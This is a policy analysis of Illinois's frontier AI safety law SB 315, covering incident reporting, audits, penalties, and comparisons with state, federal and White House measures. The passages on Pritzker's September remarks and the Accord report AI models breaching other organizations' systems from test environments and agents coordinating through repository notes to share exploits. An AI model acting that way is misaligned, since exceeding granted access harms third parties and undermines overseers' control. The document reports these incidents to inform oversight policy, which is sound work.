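A frontier developer of any size must report an incident to the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The reports are confidential, but from 2029 the agency must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

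Much of this depends on companies describing themselves honestly, so the Act also protects employees who report problems. A frontier developer may not punish or silence staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on its response. Other employees have some protection under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the legislature amended to cover good-faith reports that a developer has broken SB 315.

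### Which duties start in 2027 and which in 2028

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the legislature delayed two of the most important duties, the framework and the audit, until 2028. The Act sets no later date for the other duties, so they start when it takes effect. News reports disagree about the effective date, and Dougherty gives 1 January 2028.

| Duty | Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developers | Starts on 1 January |
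|---|---|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | No | Yes, every year | 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and risk assessments | 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Usually every three months | 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | 2027 |
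| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes | 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor | No | Yes, every year | 2028 |

The disclosure statement identifies the company, its main owners and the people officials can contact. Each large developer pays a share of the cost of administering the law through the fees.

Because the requirements take effect on different dates, large developers must summarize the risk assessments made under their frameworks in their transparency reports in 2027, before Illinois requires them to have frameworks. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires frameworks from the same companies.

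The first audit reports may also take a while to appear. A large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Once the auditor delivers the report, the developer has 30 days to publish it with redactions.

### What one developer would owe

Suppose a developer with $600 million in revenue in 2027 has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, its staff learn that they have lost control of the model and that it has injured someone.

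The company must report the incident to the emergency management agency and the attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the model is still out of control and could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. By then it should already have published a framework and filed its disclosure statement, and it must hire an auditor that year. It does not have to tell the public about the incident. If the same incident happened in March 2027, the reporting deadlines would be the same, but Illinois would not yet require the framework or the audit.

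With $400 million in revenue, the company would not be a large frontier developer, so it would not need a framework, an auditor, a disclosure statement or the summaries of risk from internal use. It would still have to report the incident by the same deadlines, but the attorney general could not fine it if it didn't, because the civil penalties in Section 25 apply only to large developers.

If the $600 million company reported the incident 30 days late, on 8 April, Illinois could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, or up to $3 million if the company had broken the law before. The amount would depend on how serious the violation was.

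These figures assume that a report 30 days late is one violation. If a court counted each day separately, a first offender could owe up to $88 million, with $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 29. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, treats the state penalties as caps on total liability of $1 million to $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum is less sure that the state laws limit penalties so tightly. The Act's wording favors the lower figure, because the legislature set a penalty of $1,000 "for each day" for a missing disclosure statement but did not write a daily penalty into Section 25.

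The U.S. House of Representatives' June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would impose daily penalties totaling up to $30 million over 30 days. But the federal deadline would be 15 days, so a company that reported on 8 April would be only 18 days late and could owe up to $18 million. The government could also fine the company with $400 million in revenue, since the draft's penalties for late reports apply to companies with revenue of at least $50 million. The draft would give companies more time to report than Illinois does, but the penalties for failing to report would be much higher.

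### The debate over audits

The yearly audit was SB 315's main new idea, and industry groups objected to it more than to the rest of the bill. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee on 20 May that Illinois would ask private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards or certification, Dougherty reported.

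The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but Illinois does not license the auditors. Financial auditors can rely on detailed accounting rules that took decades to develop. Nothing comparable exists for frontier AI, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company.

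Linero's objection is strongest when a company's framework is vague, which the company can fix itself. Under SB 315, the auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties, and assesses the developer's internal controls. If a framework commits a company to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, the auditor can look for the test results without judging how safe the model is. But if the framework only commits the company to "appropriate" testing, the auditor has to decide what is appropriate.

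Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, sees the opposite problem. A company could take every step it promised, and an auditor could confirm this, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He called the law a huge step forward, but he wants outside evaluators to judge the risks of the models themselves and whether they are ready for release.

It would be hard to satisfy both of them soon. The audit Wisor wants would need much more judgment than the one in SB 315, so it would need the kind of standards Linero says are missing. The licensing system in the June House draft would partly address this by having a federal office approve auditors' methods in advance. Illinois chose a narrower audit that companies can start sooner. That seems reasonable for a state without a large technical agency, as long as nobody takes a clean audit as proof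 that a model is safe.

The audit's second weakness is that officials may not see all of it. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the company can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The company may then redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general and the emergency management agency are entitled only to the redacted version. The company must describe and justify its redactions. It must also keep the full report, so the attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

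The rules on independence are stricter. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor still has an incentive to be lenient.

### How it compares with California and New York

SB 315 shares its basic design and most of its definitions with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025. All three use the same computing threshold and require large developers to publish frameworks.

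Illinois is generally at the stricter end. It has the same reporting deadline and maximum penalty as New York, while California allows 15 days for incident reports and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Illinois and New York also require large developers to file information about their ownership. Illinois's whistleblower rules are closer to California's, which also require developers to tell safety staff about their rights and provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

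The yearly audit is the largest difference. Dougherty reports that New York requires only one independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. California does not require one. A developer that already complies with both laws would therefore have little new to do in Illinois apart from the yearly audit. This makes the "patchwork" complaint fairly weak for frontier safety, at least for now. It could become stronger if later states copied the basic design but each added its own requirement, as Illinois did.

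### Section 17 and federal law

Section 17 of the Act also lets a developer satisfy the Illinois law by complying with a federal one, if Congress passes one and its standard is strong enough.

The emergency management agency first has to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on its website. A developer then declares that it will follow that federal standard. To the extent that it follows the standard, Illinois treats it as complying with SB 315. If it falls short, it also violates the Illinois law, so the state attorney general could seek penalties even if federal officials did nothing.

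A federal standard has to meet three main conditions:

1. Its rules for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to those of Illinois, or stricter.
2. Its purpose is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois law.
3. It requires large developers to have independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, under rules substantially equivalent to those of Illinois or stricter.

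Under the section, the federal standard does not have to require reports to Illinois, so a company could send a single report to Washington.

Section 17 addresses the industry's complaint about multiple rulebooks by letting a company follow one set of rules. It also preserves the state's minimum, because Illinois could withdraw its approval if the federal rules became weaker. This arrangement is close to what Pritzker later asked of Congress. The section does not clearly settle what happens to Illinois duties that have no federal counterpart, such as the anonymous channel for whistleblowers. A developer might argue that it had met those too by following the federal law.

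The June House draft would probably fail the first condition because it leaves out deceptive models and its 15-day deadline would be hard to call substantially equivalent to Illinois's 72 hours. In its favor, the draft covers the theft of model weights even when nobody is hurt, which the Illinois law does not. It would do well on the other conditions. Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as Illinois's, and its audits would be more frequent and more demanding.

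The result would make little difference in practice, because the draft would also bar Illinois from enforcing SB 315. Section 17 works only if Congress leaves the state law in force. Both the preemption and the draft's rules on transparency and audits would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress let them all expire, Illinois could enforce SB 315 again, but no federal minimum standards would remain.

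On 23 July, 17 days after Pritzker signed SB 315, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill based on the draft, with two more sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is much closer to the Illinois law than the draft was. It has the same 72-hour deadline, adds deceptive models to the list of incidents, and requires a yearly compliance audit in wording that often matches SB 315. It also adds help with cyberweapons to the definition of catastrophic risk, which would cover hackers who direct a model themselves, a case the Illinois law leaves out.

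| Condition in Section 17 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Probably fails: 15 days, and no mention of deceptive models | Meets it: 72 hours, with a broader definition of incidents |
| Approach to catastrophic risk | Probably meets it | Probably meets it |
| Independent audits | Meets it: every six months, including whether the framework is good enough | Probably meets it for most companies: yearly, on compliance with the framework |

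The doubt about the FRONTIER Act's audits comes from its definition of a large developer, which requires at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years and more than $50 million in revenue. The developer with $600 million in revenue would count as large in Illinois, but the federal bill would not require it to have an audit if it had spent only $800 million on AI. The federal test would, however, include the heavily funded startup with few customers that Illinois leaves out. For the biggest companies, the bill would add roughly what Wisor wanted, a second review at least every six months in which a licensed organization judges whether their safety measures are adequate.

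The bill's effect on SB 315 is less clear. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. If "new" means obligations that states create after the federal law passes, SB 315 could survive and Section 17 could work as intended. If it means obligations beyond those in the federal law, Illinois could not enforce the parts of SB 315 that go further. The bill does not define the word, and unlike the June draft, it sets no end date for the preemption.

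The sponsors did narrow the preemption in other ways. The bill would expressly preserve state laws that protect children from AI systems, and it would let states regulate how people and companies use AI, as long as they did not impose obligations on how developers build and release models. This is close to the change Bullock thought would win over most of the AI safety groups that opposed the June draft. The result was mixed for Pritzker, because the bill contained most of the Illinois safety rules but could prevent Illinois from ever making them stricter.

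## Pritzker's calls and the White House's voluntary pledges, September 2026

Pritzker had been asking for federal AI rules for months before he published the Day One Agenda. He called for a federal law when he signed SB 315 in July, and he appealed to Washington twice more in September. Trump preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord. The companies' promises included hiring outside auditors, which Illinois will require from 2028.

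### Pritzker's appeals to Washington

In the second week of September, the safety researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could destroy civilization. Reports differ on how soon he thought this might happen. *Pritzker asks feds to regulate AI amid growing concern; Trump not convinced* (Reed, 2026) said it could be within a decade. *Pritzker assembling Illinois Artificial Intelligence Cabinet to assess possible AI threats* (Armentrout) quoted him as saying that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is about four years away.

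Pritzker responded by asking Congress to hold hearings on AI safety and the federal government to adopt a coordinated plan for developing AI safely, Reed reported. He also wanted to stop AI companies and "big tech" from lobbying against regulation. Hearings would be easy to arrange, because a committee can hold them without the president's agreement and Democrats will run the committees from January. A lobbying ban would probably fail in court, since the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. The ban is not among the three technology proposals that WTTW News lists from the November agenda.

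Trump said he was less worried about such warnings than about staying ahead of China. He argued that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". He was responding to these warnings in general, and Reed reports no reply to Pritzker's list.

On 20 September, Pritzker said on national television that AI was "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons" and urged Congress to make federal rules a top priority, according to ABC News' *Gov. Pritzker* (2026). He wanted to "make sure it doesn't get out of control", not shut it down entirely. He also opposed Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people. Pritzker thought a ban was impossible because AI already exists. That argument is stronger against a ban on AI in general than against a ban on systems more powerful than today's.

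Pritzker also thought Trump was wrong to let AI companies regulate themselves, because there had been "breakouts that they don't control". He was probably thinking of several incidents that companies had disclosed over the summer. In August, Meta said that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test, after an outside testing firm accidentally gave it internet access, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI researchers described a case in which AI agents that were struggling with security tasks left notes for one another in an internal software repository, then shared partial exploits and divided up the work. The case ended with a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

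The testing firm said Meta's model had not escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment where developers run such tests, so "breakout" is imprecise in that case. But both incidents support Pritzker's broader point that the companies did not fully control their models.

The most surprising thing Pritzker said in the interview was "You can't do this state by state," because he was promoting his own state's law, and Obernolte and Trahan had made much the same argument for overriding state laws. In his November agenda, he still called for national rules, but he now specified what they should require and added his condition about state laws.

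### The Illinois AI cabinet

Two days after the interview, Pritzker signed Executive Order 2026-07, which created the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Cabinet, an advisory panel that cannot issue rules. Its members will be outside experts in fields such as academia, law and ethics, working with senior officials from eight state agencies, according to the press release quoted in *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards* (Miller, 2026). The agencies include the state police, the public health department and the utility regulator. One reader of the site complained that the panel seemed to include no one from the AI industry, which could leave it poorly informed about what companies are building. But according to the press release, members will come "from across industries and fields", so that criticism may have been premature.

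Much of the cabinet's work will be preparing for emergencies. It is supposed to develop procedures for preventing and responding to AI incidents that could endanger residents, and for protecting public buildings, water systems, schools and information systems. SB 315 does little of this because it mostly regulates developers. The cabinet and the law should complement each other fairly well, since the emergency management agency will work with the cabinet and will also receive developers' incident reports starting in January 2027.

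Pritzker also asked the cabinet to study whether several new kinds of regulation would be feasible:

- making tax incentives, permits or operating approvals for data centers depend on safety and transparency standards
- dealing with the burden that data centers place on the power grid and on electricity customers
- adding AI safety standards to state contracts
- holding AI companies strictly liable for harm, so that a victim would not have to prove that the company had been careless.

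In his December 2025 order, Trump told his advisers to leave state contracts and most data center matters out of their proposal for preemption. Illinois might therefore find it easier to defend new conditions in these areas than new duties on developers. Strict liability would be a much larger change and would probably require legislation.

Pritzker said he would name the cabinet's members "in the coming weeks", and his announcement gave no deadline for their recommendations. He published the Day One Agenda six weeks later, which left the cabinet little time to contribute to it. Pritzker described the cabinet as a step Illinois could take while it waited for federal action. Armentrout also linked the cabinet to the 2028 presidential race, in which several possible candidates want voters to see them as thoughtful about AI.

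### The June order on voluntary reviews

The Trump administration had been working on its own approach since 2 June, when the president signed Executive Order 14409. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had been due to sign a broader draft on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

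The order mostly concerns cybersecurity. It told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist with cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask the government whether a model it was working on qualified, and then give officials access to it for up to 30 days. During that time the government and the developer could choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model early and use it to strengthen their defenses.

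According to the Federal Register's text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days come before a model's release to the other trusted partners, so officials could see it more than a month before the public does. Some descriptions get this slightly wrong. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* counts the 30 days back from the model's release to the public.

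A company can tell whether its model has passed Illinois's computing threshold, but only officials know exactly where a classified threshold lies. The federal tests also cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was useless for hacking but very good at designing pathogens might not qualify.

Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license for AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that this could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or 30 days were too short to find a model's risks, and noted that the order relies on existing funding. Ten days after Trump signed it, his administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model. A developer deciding whether to accept a voluntary review would probably consider that the government had other ways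 to get what it wanted.

On 4 August, officials presented the finished review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. According to Nolan, it reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined those terms. It appears to exclude models with openly downloadable weights, including Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which worry Washington most.

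Critics of the framework disagreed about how much regulation AI needs, but they all disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Trahan argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the administration was creating in private a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more burdensome than Biden's policies. His concern is reasonable even though the reviews are voluntary, because customers might prefer models the government had reviewed. Smaller and open-source developers had the same worry.

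### The White House Accord

The Accord is public and covers more risks than the June order. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. (Reports on the December deadlines list SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.) It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

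1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
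4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Large companies have managed financial risks in a similar way for decades, with internal auditors, outside accountants and an audit committee of the board. But in finance, the law requires much of this, and accountants follow detailed rules on what to check.

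Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases relevant to the part about hacking, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organizations' systems without permission. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them either way. The Accord creates no legal duties, but Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

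On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presented this as the start of a new era, but the law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The new name is somewhat confusing because most people use "superintelligence" only for AI that would far surpass human abilities, which is what Sanders wants to ban. The White House now uses the term for all AI, including existing chatbots.

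### The December deadlines

The Accord originally had no timetable. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), a White House task force formally adopted its charter in October and met the six companies on 3 December to agree on one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the timetable covers four central goals of the Accord.

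Each company is supposed to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews. Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

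Under this timetable, companies will hire auditors up to a month before they have agreed on minimum standards for the controls the auditors will check. This might not cause much trouble, since an auditor could spend January learning how the company works. But if the standards are vague, the industry's objection to the Illinois audits, that they depend on subjective judgments, could also be made against these.

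The timetable is still at least a year ahead of Illinois's. At least two signers had also already brought in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in October that it had given staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors.

### How the Accord differs from a binding audit law

The table compares the Accord with SB 315.

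| Question | White House Accord | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part? | Nobody, but six companies signed | Every large frontier developer |
| Who sets the standard? | The companies, which agreed to develop standards together | The legislature sets the topics, and each developer writes its own framework |
| Who sees the results? | A committee of the company's board | The public and state officials, with redactions |
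| What follows a breach? | No legal penalty | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Participation matters most for companies that have not signed. Microsoft, for instance, discussed the review framework with officials in August but is not one of the six signers. A new developer could also decide that audits were too expensive, ignore the Accord, and gain an advantage over rivals that paid for them. A law removes that advantage by applying to every company above its thresholds.

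The Accord and the Illinois law are closer on who sets the standard, because Illinois gives developers a lot of freedom to decide what to promise in their frameworks. The Accord is more demanding on audits. Its outside auditors are supposed to judge whether a company's controls work, and the company is supposed to fix the problems they find. The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance, and the law does not clearly require a company to correct every weakness. On paper, the Accord's audit is therefore closer to what Scott Wisor wanted from Illinois.

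Outsiders may never learn whether the companies meet that higher standard. Under the Accord, auditors report to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish their findings or send them to the government. An independent committee is better than none, but its members owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. In Illinois, even a redacted report will show the public that an audit took place and what the auditor broadly concluded.

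A company that broke its promises under the Accord would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. If it had told customers it was complying, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat that claim as a deceptive business practice. But the case would depend on exactly what the company had said, and on whether an administration that prefers self-policing wanted to bring it. Illinois could seek a fine for the violation itself without showing that the company had deceived anyone.

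For Pritzker, the Accord has one advantage over the federal bills. It is not a law, so it cannot preempt SB 315. It also cannot replace SB 315 under Section 17, which accepts only federal standards that require audits. A company that signed the Accord must still comply with all of SB 315, though it could probably use the same auditor for both if the auditor met the state's independence rules.

### The case for voluntary commitments

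The administration's main argument is that regulation slows innovation and that the United States must not slow down while it competes with China. In the June order, Trump credited the country's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

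Speed is a better argument for the Accord than China is. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while Congress had spent more than a year arguing over preemption without passing a law on frontier AI. Companies can also revise a flawed voluntary standard in weeks, which is useful while nobody knows how best to audit a frontier developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends pilot projects and research into making AI systems easier to audit, and the Accord could provide some of both.

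The argument about competition is weaker, because the audits in the Accord would cost a company about the same if the law required them. Six of the leading companies have accepted these costs, so they presumably do not think audits will make them lose to China. A badly written law could do more damage than a short pledge, which is a reason to write the law carefully, and the companies' experience with the Accord should help Congress do so.

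Critics answer that voluntary commitments are least reliable when they matter most. A company has little reason to break a promise that is easy to keep. But if an auditor found a serious problem just before a major release, the company could lose billions of dollars by waiting, and a competitor might release its own model first. Pritzker's objection to letting companies "self-govern and self-regulate" is strongest in this situation. The summer's incidents are weaker evidence for it than he suggested, because the companies probably disclosed most of them without being legally required to. SB 315 had not yet taken effect. California's similar law had, but both mainly cover incidents that injure people.

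Even OpenAI, which signed the Accord, wrote in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms". *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for credible oversight of auditors and clear rules on liability. Companies would struggle to provide either through a pledge, because they would be choosing their own overseers and deciding when they had to pay damages.

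The White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. This would make the audits compulsory, but it would also revive the dispute over preemption, because Congress would have to decide whether states could still require more.

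## The agenda for the new Congress, 4 November 2026

If Congress turned the Accord into law, it would have to decide how much regulation to leave to the states. Pritzker answered that question the day after the election, in a 75-page plan for the Democrats who had just won both chambers. Three of its roughly 200 proposals form what WTTW News calls a "comprehensive federal digital protection framework", which covers privacy, AI safety and data centers.

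### How Pritzker's office compiled the agenda

Pritzker gave the plan to NBC News first and then presented it at Columbus Park, on Chicago's West Side. Senator Tammy Duckworth and his lieutenant governor, Juliana Stratton, stood beside him. Stratton had won the state's other Senate seat the night before. A governor cannot introduce a bill in Congress, so Pritzker expects Duckworth and Stratton to carry the agenda for him, according to *Pritzker releases 200-point national agenda* (Szalinski, 2026).

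Most of the proposals came from the state government. The State of Illinois Newsroom announced that Pritzker had told his deputy governors and state agencies to identify the federal decisions, funding cuts and program changes that had most harmed the state's services, and what Congress could do about them immediately. Szalinski reports that the governor's office had been recording federal policy changes for two years, expecting that Democrats would one day have a chance to reverse them.

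Much of the agenda asks Congress to restore what federal programs have lost. Pritzker wants Congress to repeal the cuts to Medicaid and food assistance in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the law from which the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. He also wants it to bring back larger tax credits for health insurance and return the Department of Education to full capacity. Some requests are local, such as federal help to reopen a beef plant in Joslin, Illinois, and full funding for the Brandon Road project, a barrier meant to keep invasive carp out of the Great Lakes.

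This method fits AI poorly, because Congress has no AI safety law to restore, so Pritzker had to ask for something new. The closest equivalent was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about their most powerful models and share the results of safety tests. Its initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations, the number Illinois later used. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

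### Where AI stands among the other requests

In his announcement, Pritzker presented AI as one of several large causes he was renewing, including universal health care, a higher minimum wage and an end to the war in Iran. The table compares the AI request with three issues that got more attention at the launch.

| Issue | What Pritzker asked for | How specific he was |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Repeal of the Medicaid cuts, and larger insurance tax credits | Names the law and the provisions |
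| Immigration | An end to mass round-ups, limits on warrantless arrests, and more oversight | Fairly specific on enforcement, general on wider reform |
| Wages | A federal minimum wage above $7.25 an hour | Gave no figure at the launch |
| AI | Federal requirements for risk assessment, testing and monitoring | Names three kinds of duty |

The missing wage figure is a little surprising because Pritzker called for a federal minimum of $25 an hour in April, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Stratton has proposed the same amount. So he sometimes asks for less in the agenda than in speeches, and a short AI proposal does not necessarily mean that he has no view on the details.

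Pritzker told NBC News that he had left comprehensive immigration reform off the list because it was too complex and needed a longer discussion, according to the excerpt that Miller published. He still renewed his call for it in the announcement, so some reports include it in the agenda. A federal AI law is also complex, and Congress had already spent eighteen months arguing about one, but Pritzker kept AI on the list, presumably because he thought Congress could act on it soon. By then he could point to three state laws and a bipartisan House bill with similar requirements.

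*Pritzker pitches policy playbook for Democrat-controlled Congress* (Reed, 2026) reports that Pritzker called the whole package "a practical road map for governing" and denied that it was a list of abstract goals. That is a fair description of the education proposals, several of which name a bill for Congress to pass, but it fits the AI proposal less well. The FRONTIER Act had been before the House since July, but WTTW News does not report that Pritzker endorsed it or any other AI bill. Endorsing the FRONTIER Act would have been awkward because it might stop Illinois from enforcing parts of SB 315.

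### Risk assessment, testing and monitoring

Pritzker asked for "federal requirements", which rules out a voluntary pledge like the Accord. He named three kinds of duty, and Congress could impose any of them without the others.

In a risk assessment, a developer estimates what harm a model could do and how likely that harm is. Some of the evidence comes from testing, which might involve asking biologists to try to get the model's help in making a pathogen and seeing how far they get. Monitoring continues after the model is in use, because people may find abilities that the tests missed or ways around the safeguards.

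The reported wording doesn't specify who these duties would cover or what would happen to a company that ignored them. SB 315 is the best guide to what Pritzker would want, since he said in July that Congress should pass similar legislation. But he may ask Congress for something different from what he accepted in a state law, because Congress has far more money, expertise and power over the industry.

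| Question | Reported wording of the agenda | What Illinois law suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers and models? | "AI", with no threshold | Frontier models, with most duties on large frontier developers |
| Which agency? | None named | No direct equivalent, because Illinois uses its emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Must a model pass tests before release? | Testing, with no mention of a pass mark | No |
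| Are there outside audits? | Not mentioned | Yes, every year |
| What are the penalties? | Not mentioned | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Who pays for harm? | Not mentioned | Unsettled: the state's AI cabinet is studying strict liability |

The law's cost would depend most on which developers it covered. If Congress followed SB 315, the duties would fall on a small number of companies. But "AI risk assessment" could also describe what Colorado required in the law that xAI challenged, which made companies assess whether the AI they used for decisions about jobs, loans or housing might discriminate. A federal version would cover thousands of employers and banks. Pritzker compared AI to nuclear weapons in September, which suggests that he was thinking mainly of frontier models. But Illinois also regulates AI in therapy and hiring, so he may want both.

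Whether a model has to pass its tests matters even more. American law uses both approaches. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, but a carmaker can sell a new car after certifying for itself that the car meets federal safety standards. Officials can order a recall later if the carmaker was wrong.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. If the law required only testing, the developer would have to record the result and perhaps publish a summary, but it could still release the model. If the law also required models to pass the tests, the developer would have to fix the problem before release. SB 315 is closer to a testing-only law, because each developer decides in its own framework what level of risk it will accept. Either kind of law could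 be consistent with Pritzker's stated aim of keeping AI from getting "out of control" without shutting it down.

The choice of agency would matter most in the next two years, while Trump appoints the officials. The June House draft relied on CAISI, in the Commerce Department, and Trump's order gave the NSA a central role in the voluntary reviews. Congress could make the law less dependent on either agency by also letting state attorneys general enforce it, as the June draft would have done.

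The most notable omission from the reported wording is outside audits, the main thing Illinois added to what California and New York require. Pritzker may have meant to include them in monitoring. But if Congress took his three duties literally and left audits out, a developer could not use the federal law to satisfy SB 315 under Section 17 and would have to follow both laws.

Monitoring has the opposite problem, because Illinois law offers little to copy. SB 315 requires incident reports, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Neither is a general duty to monitor how a model behaves in public use. A federal requirement could go well beyond Illinois law, but it would have to address privacy. The simplest way for a company to detect misuse is to examine what its customers write, and Pritzker asks for stronger privacy protection in the same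 framework.

### The condition about state laws

Pritzker wants Congress to follow the states' lead and leave in place what they have "already done on these topics", WTTW News reported. That would therefore include state action on privacy and data centers as well as AI.

He most likely wants a federal floor in all three areas. But "already done" could also describe a weaker arrangement, in which Congress leaves existing state laws alone and blocks new ones. Illinois could then keep SB 315 but not strengthen it, and a state such as Michigan or Massachusetts could not pass its own version. The FRONTIER Act might have this effect, depending on how courts read its ban on "new" obligations.

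Pritzker would technically meet his condition by accepting such a bill. The part about following the states' lead would be harder to satisfy, because states could no longer pass new laws. Illinois learned from the California and New York laws before it added yearly audits, and a freeze would end that kind of learning. But companies have a stronger claim to relief from laws that do not exist yet than from laws they already follow. A compromise that protected existing laws would at least be easier to negotiate than a pure floor.

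### Privacy and the Biometric Information Privacy Act

Pritzker proposed "durable federal privacy laws". Congress has protected particular kinds of information, such as medical records and data about young children, but it has never passed a general privacy law. By "durable", Pritzker probably meant protections that would survive a change of government. The Federal Communications Commission adopted privacy rules for internet providers in 2016, but Congress canceled them a few months later, after Republicans took control in Washington.

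Illinois has a strong interest in how Congress writes such a law because of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The legislature passed it in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and customers worried about who would get their fingerprint data, which, unlike a password, can't be changed if stolen.

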